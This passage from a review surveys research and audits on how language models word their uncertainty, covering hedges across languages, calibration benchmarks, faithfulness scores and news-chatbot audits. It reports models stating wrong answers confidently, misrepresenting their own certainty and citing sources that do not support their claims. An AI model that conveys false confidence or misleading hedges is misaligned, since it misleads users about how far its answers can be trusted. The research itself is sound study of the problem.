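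Models also choose different markers in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include an epistemic marker in each answer. Speakers of each language then judged how strong the markers were. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges. Strengtheners made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

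Rathi and colleagues point out that this pattern matches how people speak, since linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge by default and that German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. But GPT-4o answered the same questions about equally well in Japanese and Mandarin (77% and 76% right), so much of the difference in its wording reflects the language rather than the reliability of its answers. A bilingual user who compared a hedged Japanese answer with a confident Mandarin one could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Mandarin answer was more reliable.

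### When the doubt is the model's own

These tests give good evidence that large recent models share most of people's vocabulary for probability. But in nearly all of them, the probability came from outside the model, either as the belief of someone like Maria or as a number in the prompt. When a chatbot writes "The canal probably opened in 1869", nobody has given it a number to translate. A model could pass every one of these vocabulary tests and still choose its own hedges out of habit, regardless of how confident it is.

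GPT-4o may read probability phrases much as people do but use them differently. It was one of the seven models whose readings were closer to the typical human reading than individual people's were. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted it to use such phrases in its own answers to science questions, then calculated the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was right. The number was about 36% for "very likely", which people take to mean about 85%, and zero for "likely". These numbers reflect GPT-4o's record when it used the phrases, not what it would say they mean, and the estimates for rarely used phrases are probably rough.

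## Benchmarks: stated confidence against actual confidence

A model that interprets probability words correctly may still misuse them in its own answers, as GPT-4o did with "very likely". Benchmarks test for such mismatches across large sets of questions. Researchers mostly compare a model's stated percentages with its accuracy, but they more often compare its words with its actual confidence, which they estimate by asking the question again.

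### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a percentage from a model is to ask for one. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ended each multiple-choice question with a request for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and noted that a pure guess among four options should be given 25. Other researchers ask after the model has answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate request for only a whole number, where 0 meant almost no chance of being right, 70 moderate confidence and 100 total certainty. Researchers can also ask before the model tries the question, which gives a forecast of its ability instead of a judgement of a finished answer.

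Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence on maths questions. In 2023 Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked models trained with human feedback to give their confidence as a number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), these numbers could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, though they were still too high when the request was plain. This was useful because anyone can ask for a number, while companies often hide the token probabilities of their best models.

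According to the same paper, small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### How good the numbers are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 larger models on 200 questions that they kept private, so that no model could have seen them in training. Some were puzzles about moving objects, and some were precise calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something that only a person on the spot could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

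They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer stated at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence will average 0.1875.

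| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing and saying 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, but this doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is a clear failure of calibration. It gave nearly all its answers a probability of either about 25% or more than 80%.

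Later tests also found large differences between models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, overstated its accuracy by 10 points, and the worst model did so by 60.

High confidence ratings can also be too common to be useful. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.4, and 22 of them were wrong. It gave only five answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and four of those were wrong. A user who checked only those five would have caught four errors and missed 22. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread more widely over the scale.

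On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't help a reader judge whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a reader could learn more from the number about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right.

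### Forecasting its own proofs

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated, and the model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

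| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each problem but solved only 10% of them, so its forecasts were very poorly calibrated. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician choosing which problems to give the model would do well to follow its ranking and ignore the percentages.

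The model's Brier score was 0.351. Saying 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09 but given no ranking.

The selection of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model kept only those it rated at 50% or more. The list therefore contains many problems it overrated and leaves out those it underrated. A person who listed only the problems she expected to solve would also seem somewhat overconfident. With only nine successes, the AUC is also a rough estimate.

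These tests include none of the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Such tests may lag behind partly because new benchmarks usually rank models by accuracy alone, a practice that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes.

### Percentages or hedges

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared four measures of GPT-5 mini's confidence on the same sets of factual questions: the wording of its ordinary answers, the wording of its answers when told to hedge if unsure, the percentages it gave on request, and the agreement among its repeated answers. To score the wording, they trained a small model on human ratings of hedges. Each cell below gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUC (higher is better).

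| Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.57 |
| Wording when told to hedge | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.26 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.81 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, percentages separated right answers from wrong ones much better than hedges did, but they were further from the model's real accuracy. Developers can often fix that by adjusting the percentages to match measured accuracy, so percentages were the better signal for deciding which answers to check.

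SimpleQA looks different partly because Tao and colleagues treated "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, which raises the AUC of a model that declines questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of SimpleQA questions right, so it has many such questions to decline.

### The faithfulness score

Accuracy can't show whether a hedge matches the model's own confidence. For that, Yona and colleagues proposed their faithfulness score in 2024. For an answer containing $n$ claims, it is

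$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i\right|$$

Suppose a model writes "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", and 8 of 20 further answers contradict it. The model's actual confidence is 12/20, or 0.6. The plain statement has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. If the model had used a word like "probably" to give the claim a decisiveness of 0.7, the gap would be 0.1 and the score 0.9. Too much hedging also lowers the score. Wording with a decisiveness of 0.2 would be 0.4 below the model's confidence and would score 0.6, the same as the plain statement.

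A model that never hedges can still get a high average on this score. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average score equals its average confidence. On easy questions, where it gives the same answer 95% of the time, it would score 0.95.

Yona and colleagues therefore also report a confidence-adjusted version. They sort answers into ten groups by actual confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the score within each group, and give each group equal weight so that easy questions don't dominate. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95, for an average of 0.5.

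It is tempting to treat 0.5 as the score for wording that has nothing to do with confidence, but it is only the score for constant certainty. A model that gave every answer a decisiveness of $d$ would have an average gap of $(d^2 + (1-d)^2)/2$, assuming that its confidence was spread evenly within each group. That gives much higher scores to models that hedge everything:

| How the model words its answers | Adjusted score |
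|---|---|
| Always plainly (1) | 0.50 |
| Always at 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always at 0.5 | 0.75 |
| At a random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |

Yona and colleagues say that random decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true if the wording switches at random between complete certainty and none, but not if it takes every level in between. A model can raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 just by saying "maybe" about everything, so a score in that range is good evidence of faithfulness only if the model also hedges more on its less certain answers.

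### Results for words

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models, including GPT-4, on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the decisiveness of each answer matched the model's confidence. Without special instructions the models scored 0.52 to 0.57, because they answered plainly even when their answers varied from one attempt to the next. Telling them to hedge when unsure helped some of them. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set, the highest score in the study, but most scores stayed below 0.6. Even for the best combinations of model and instructions, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related, because the models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated some doubtful ones plainly.

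These models are now old, and two sets of questions is a narrow test. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of 10 datasets, which cover subjects including maths, science and common sense. It compared a plain prompt with four prompts that ask for uncertainty. The table gives the adjusted score for some of the models, averaged over the datasets. The last column uses whichever prompt did best on each dataset.

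| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

No model averaged more than 0.62, even with the best prompt picked after the fact. That is less than a model would get for saying "maybe" every time. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, and the exact wording of the request for uncertainty made little difference overall. Liu and colleagues also calculated the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence for each model. It was clearly positive for only two of the 16. (They went on to design prompts that raise the score.)

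Some of the scores below 0.5 may result from how they are calculated. When a model is almost always sure of its answer, most of the ten confidence groups are empty or nearly empty, and the average depends on how the researchers handle those groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset with the plain prompt and 0.26 on another, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

Liu and colleagues also found only weak to moderate links between faithfulness and ordinary calibration, so improving one may not improve the other.

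### Does each model have its own dialect?

These scores judge a model's words by what people take them to mean. A model that used "perhaps" for answers it was 90% sure of would confuse people, but if it always did so, regular users or software could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this kind of consistency.

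They gave each marker a *marker internal confidence*, the model's average actual confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" is 0.7. They treated a plain statement as a marker too. They tested how well these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences, both on the same dataset and on different ones. They also scored how consistently the model ranked its markers across datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

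| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Same ranking? | Same ranking, without plain statements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Within one kind of task, a marker such as "probably" means roughly the same thing each time, but its meaning shifts when the task changes. For GPT-5, this change raised the error from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who learned from history questions how often a model's "probably" answers are correct could be far off on legal questions.

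The ranking columns show that most of the consistency comes from the difference between plain and hedged statements. Among hedges alone, most models don't keep "probably" and "possibly" in a stable order. A user could reasonably learn to trust a model's plain answers more than its hedged ones, but would learn much less from comparing one hedge with another.

A model can also have low error when its markers carry little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors of the 13 models, at 0.08 on the same dataset and 0.12 on others, but its confidence was nearly the same behind every marker, with a typical spread of only 8% of the average. If a model is about 95% sure whichever marker it uses, predicting 95% for all of them is accurate, but the markers reveal almost nothing about differences in its confidence.

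### Learning what a marker is worth

Duan and colleagues went further in the work that found GPT-4o's odd use of "very likely". Their method, VOCAL, learns a number for every marker a given model uses, but it learns them from right and wrong answers instead of from the model's actual confidence. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers and require it to express its uncertainty in words.
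2. List the markers in each answer and record whether the answer was right.
3. Give each marker a number between 0 and 1, and score each answer by averaging the numbers of its markers.
4. Adjust the numbers until high scores go with right answers and low scores with wrong ones as closely as possible.

If every answer had only one marker, the best number for a marker would simply be the share of answers with it that were right. The table sets some of GPT-4o's numbers for science questions beside the human readings:

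| Marker | GPT-4o's learned number | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |

By these numbers, GPT-4o was slightly more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "almost certain", which is the opposite of what a reader would assume.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether the learned numbers could pick out wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scoring GPT-4o's markers by their human meanings gave an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than chance because the more confident wording went with wrong answers slightly more often. The learned numbers raised the AUC to about 0.6. Elsewhere the gains were mostly smaller. The best results were around 0.7, similar to those of methods that need several answers to each question, whereas VOCAL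 needs only one once someone has learned the numbers.

Duan and colleagues steadied their estimates for rare markers with a step that looks questionable. They pulled the estimates for similarly spelled markers towards each other, based on shared three-letter sequences. This treats the opposites "likely" and "unlikely" as near-synonyms, because they share four of the six sequences they contain between them. The pull is weak, but it has the most effect on markers with little data.

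A developer could use VOCAL to flag doubtful answers, but it doesn't change what a model writes, so a person who reads "very likely" will still take it in its usual sense.

### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and the many phrases such as "wait, let me check" in those steps might be better evidence of doubt than a single hedge in a short answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the decisiveness of each step and compared it with the model's confidence in that step. The study tested seven models on five datasets of hard maths, science, law and multi-step puzzles.

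Resampling a whole chain doesn't work well, because the next attempt may take a different route. So for up to 20 steps in each chain, the researchers kept everything before the step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also estimated confidence in two other ways, from token probabilities alone and from those probabilities combined with the model's internal activations.

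The three estimates of confidence gave different results for the same text. Across individual steps, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with activations and 0.16 with resampling. How faithfully a reasoning model seems to express its doubts depends heavily on which estimate the researcher chooses.

Most of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.79. These scores look better than those of ordinary models, but what counts as a good score is different here because Gani and colleagues changed the adjusted score to cover only the range of confidence a model actually shows. If a model's confidence ran evenly from 0.6 to 0.9, it would score 0.75 by always sounding certain and 0.93 by always wording its steps at 0.75.

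The comparison between matched models is more informative. Gani and colleagues took two ordinary models and versions of the same models that other researchers had trained on two million examples of long reasoning. This is how they did on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated using activations:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
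| The same, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the training, the models expressed much less confidence, but their measured confidence rose slightly. They seem to have learned the hesitant style of the examples without the matching uncertainty. If so, a reader who sees such a model second-guess itself would be wrong to conclude that it is unsure. Prompts that make ordinary models more faithful had almost no effect on the reasoning models' scores.

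### How far to trust the scores

A model can repeat a mistake and still be faithful. If all 20 further answers also give 1859 as the canal's opening date, the plain statement "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" gets a perfect score. This happens on a large scale with hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 worded its steps at 0.68 on average, and its average confidence by resampling was 0.65. The two averages match well, but only 6% of its final answers were right. (Many steps may have been sound even where the final answer was wrong.)

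Twenty resamples also give only a rough estimate of a model's actual confidence. If a model would agree with its own answer 60% of the time in the long run, an estimate from 20 samples will typically be off by about 9 points. A model that worded such answers perfectly would therefore score about 0.91 on average, not 1. This error matters little when comparing models over thousands of answers, but it could easily make the score for a single answer misleading.

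The other half of the score depends on a second model, which rates how decisive each answer sounds. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra and checked it on 100 answers that they had rewritten with common hedges. Its scores generally agreed with the ratings of the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 300 rewritten answers, the same set-up's scores correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings. Liu and colleagues' own judge and prompt reached 0.67. Gani and colleagues reported 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge.

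Tao and colleagues found the same weakness with a larger set of hedged sentences. With the 2024 prompt, even GPT-5 typically missed the human rating by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. A shorter, direct prompt reduced the error to about 14 points, and a small model they trained on human ratings reduced it to 7. Seventeen points is about the difference between "likely" and "very likely", so the judge's errors may account for some of the unfaithfulness in the earlier results.

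Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings and kept the 12,762 that fell close to the average for each level of confidence. This gives a consistent target for training a judge, but it removes ratings from people who read a hedge differently from most, so the remaining ratings vary less than real readers' judgments do.

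## Audits: how often assistants hedge unasked

Most people who use a chatbot don't ask it how sure it is, so the hedges that matter most to them are the ones it writes unprompted. In an audit, researchers or journalists ask a model questions without telling it how to word its answers, then record how often the answers signal doubt and how often they are wrong.

### Nine models in 2023

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) audited nine models between June and November 2023, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude families. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice exam questions in 49 ways, for a total of 125,244 queries. To count epistemic markers, they read samples of the answers and wrote search patterns for 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges, revising the patterns until they were more than 90% accurate.

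One of the 49 prompts simply posed the question, and only about 5% of the answers to it contained any epistemic marker. The share rose to 16% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% for prompts that asked for an expression of certainty.

The 5% figure probably understates how often these models hedged in ordinary chats, because a model that answers "(A)" has little opportunity to say "I think". But it is the closest thing to a default rate for that generation of models.

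Across the other 48 prompts, the models used strengtheners more often than hedges, in 20% of answers compared with 14%. Answers with a strengthener were wrong 47% of the time and answers with a hedge 68% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who trusted every answer that said "I'm certain" would have accepted a wrong one nearly half the time.

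GPT and most LLaMA-2 models used far more strengtheners than hedges, while Claude 2 was more balanced. The smallest LLaMA-2 model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, used more hedges than strengtheners. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Wrong answers in 2026

*Wrong with Confidence* is a more careful study of default answers. Its researchers registered their hypotheses before they scored any answers, and two of them coded the wording by hand. At the end of May 2026, they asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing a key detail, for a total of 1,420 answers.

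The raters sorted each answer into one of three levels. Answers with phrases such as "I think" or "might" counted as "hedged", and answers with words such as "definitely" counted as "assertive". All other answers went into a middle level, which included plain statements but also weak hedges such as "likely" and "generally".

The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, and the other unhedged ones were in the middle level. Because that level includes "likely", the share of wrong answers that gave readers no hint of doubt was probably somewhat below 75%.

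The models did hedge more when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). That difference is statistically solid but not much use to a reader. For a signal that is either present or absent, the AUC depends only on the two rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

With all three levels, the researchers got 0.56, close to what Tao and colleagues found for GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording on two of their three question sets.

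The percentages imply that the models got about 651 of their attempted answers right and 518 wrong. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would have checked about 200 and caught 128 errors, but missed 390. The unhedged answers were right only 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the hedged ones. The reader from the earlier example, who should check any answer less than 80% likely to be right, would have had to check both kinds, so the hedges would not have changed what she checked.

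| Model | Errors on clear questions | Errors with a detail missing | Wrong answers not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

Google's Gemma 4 hedged about 39% of its wrong answers, twice the rate of its predecessor, Gemma 3. This is an improvement only if Gemma 4 didn't also hedge a larger share of its right answers.

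The high error rates are partly due to the choice of questions. Some were written to trip models up, and 14 referred to answer options that the prompt didn't show. On ordinary trivia, the models got 18.4% of the clear questions wrong.

Several features of the study could also have affected the hedging rate. Every prompt included the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model may drop hedges first when it shortens an answer. The raters also had trouble identifying hedges, and their initial agreement was only 0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They re-read their definitions, scored the wording again and agreed completely. This shows that they had settled on one rule, but ordinary readers might still classify the same answers differently.

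Models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted in these results, compared with 5% in 2023. The difference may only reflect the question format, since the 2023 questions were multiple-choice and these mostly called for a written answer. It therefore does not establish that models have become more open about doubt.

### Questions with something missing

The researchers created the second version of each question by removing the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can answer that reliably, and the sensible response is to ask which chief.

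The models declined to answer the vague questions 33.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 32% to 36%. Otherwise they picked one meaning and answered. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on the clear questions to 52.0% on the vague ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the clear version 97 times and right only on the vague version 20 times.

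The model hedged 27.3% of its wrong answers to the vague questions and 22.3% of its wrong answers to the clear ones, a difference that could easily be chance, even though having to guess what a question means is an obvious reason to hedge. It mentioned the missing context or stated its assumption in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). A sentence such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo" would have been far more informative to the user than "I think".

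An early release of the study reported different figures because both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers then relabelled 247 replies so that asking a question back no longer counted as a mistake, and replaced the earlier figures with the ones above. An audit that counts such questions as mistakes will underrate the models that handle doubt best.

### Chatbots and the news

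People mostly use finished products, which can search the web and are given company instructions that users don't see. Journalists have tested several of these products on news. Their audits measure errors better than hedges, but some recorded both.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its 134 errors, or 89%, carried no warning.

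Perplexity got 37% of queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong, while Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they declined less often. This would have made it harder for subscribers to tell which answers to doubt.

Links can also make an answer look more certain than it is. In the same test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in a later audit, described "ceremonial citations" that suggest thorough research but don't support the claims beside them.

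*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is a much larger audit. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant issue in 45% of them. Gemini's rate was 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%.

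The broadcasters complained repeatedly about confident wording, but they gave examples rather than counts. When the Finnish-language team asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines an over-confident tone as one likely to mislead users about how certain the facts are. One of its examples is a reply that Donald Trump was not only starting a trade war but had already escalated it. The toolkit attributes this reply to Perplexity, while the main report attributes the same words to ChatGPT, so the examples are a poor basis for ranking the products on tone.

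Later results look better on accuracy. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that the American radio network ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and worded half the questions as if the story were true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it correctly somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion.

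This strict definition catches failures that a count of hedges would miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer then laid out the story, adding only in the sixth paragraph, and again at the end, that no official source seemed to confirm the figure. An audit that searched for hedges would record the answer as hedged, but a user who read only the first few lines would have seen the false story attributed to a respectable source, with no caveat.

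An answer can also convey doubt without an epistemic marker. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. This tells the reader what is wrong with the evidence, much as an intelligence analyst would.

### Fewer refusals

Declining to answer is a blunt way to express doubt, and chatbots now do it much less often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard links the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events.

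If the remaining answers were all debunks, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had stopped refusing, and right and wrong answers had replaced the refusals in roughly equal numbers. Users who had learned to treat a refusal as a warning no longer got one. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate of repeated falsehoods was a little over 28% by January 2026, though this figure covers 11 chatbots and a new set of ten claims.

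Refusals also fell in the broadcasters' tests, from 3% of questions in a first round that the BBC ran alone in December 2024 to 17 of 3,113 (0.5%) in the larger later round.

Other kinds of caution remain common. *Wrong with Confidence* also included 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. About 91% of the answers contained a safety caveat when the user gave no identity, and 99% did when the user claimed to be a patient. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher made no clear difference. These caveats warn about the hazard rather than the reliability of the answer, so they are no better than routine disclaimers at helping readers spot doubtful answers.

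### What can change between two audits

An audit describes one product at one time, and companies often change the product as soon as they see the results. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If someone repeated the test with the same questions, both companies would look better, even if their products handled other false stories no differently.

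Audits also differ in how they access the models. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, logged 39 major errors by chatbots over five months, such as calling an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer access, which doesn't behave like the consumer product. The objection is reasonable, because the instructions a company adds to its own app (the system prompt) can tell a model to be brief, cite sources or hedge, and developer access may leave these out. But outsiders who test the app can't see those instructions, so they can't tell whether the model or the instructions caused a missing hedge. Full Fact's count also can't be converted to an error rate, because it lacks a total number of questions.

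Web search adds more variation. In January 2026, two days after the US attack on Caracas, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT about it using a prompt that *Wired* had tried before. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concluded in CJR that chatbots search inconsistently, so the same question can get an up-to-date answer on one attempt and an outdated one on the next. The sources a search finds also matter. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned media more often in answers that failed to debunk a story.

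Most of these audits use only one answer per question from each product, so chance variation can affect their results. The Tow Center warned that anyone who repeated its queries would probably get different answers. Over 1,600 queries, much of this variation averages out, but a comparison of two products on 30 questions each could easily favor the other product if repeated.

On the BBC's own questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the fall reflects both changes in the models and the switch from paid to free versions.

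The news audits report how often chatbots were wrong, and the Tow Center also reported how often ChatGPT signalled doubt, but none of them reports how often the chatbots hedged answers they got right. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an AUC for the hedges in these products, as the researchers did for the five open-weight models. A chatbot that hedged half of its errors would look candid in a news audit even if it also hedged half of its correct answers.

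## Training data and graders: why models sound sure

Developers build an assistant in stages, and hedges can disappear at any of them. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. It then learns from example answers, and then from ratings, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. Many developers also train the model on problems with checkable answers and choose between versions partly by benchmark scores. Some researchers have compared models from different stages, which shows only correlation. Others have shown cause by changing the wording or the reward and measuring the result.

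### Source text

Suppose an obituary in a local newspaper gives a man's birthday as 7 March. The writer knew the date and stated it plainly. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns the form of such sentences much better than the individual dates, so it can state a birthday just as plainly without knowing it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that base models will make factual errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover how answers are worded, but a model that imitates plain sentences will probably state an invented date just as plainly, without a hedge.

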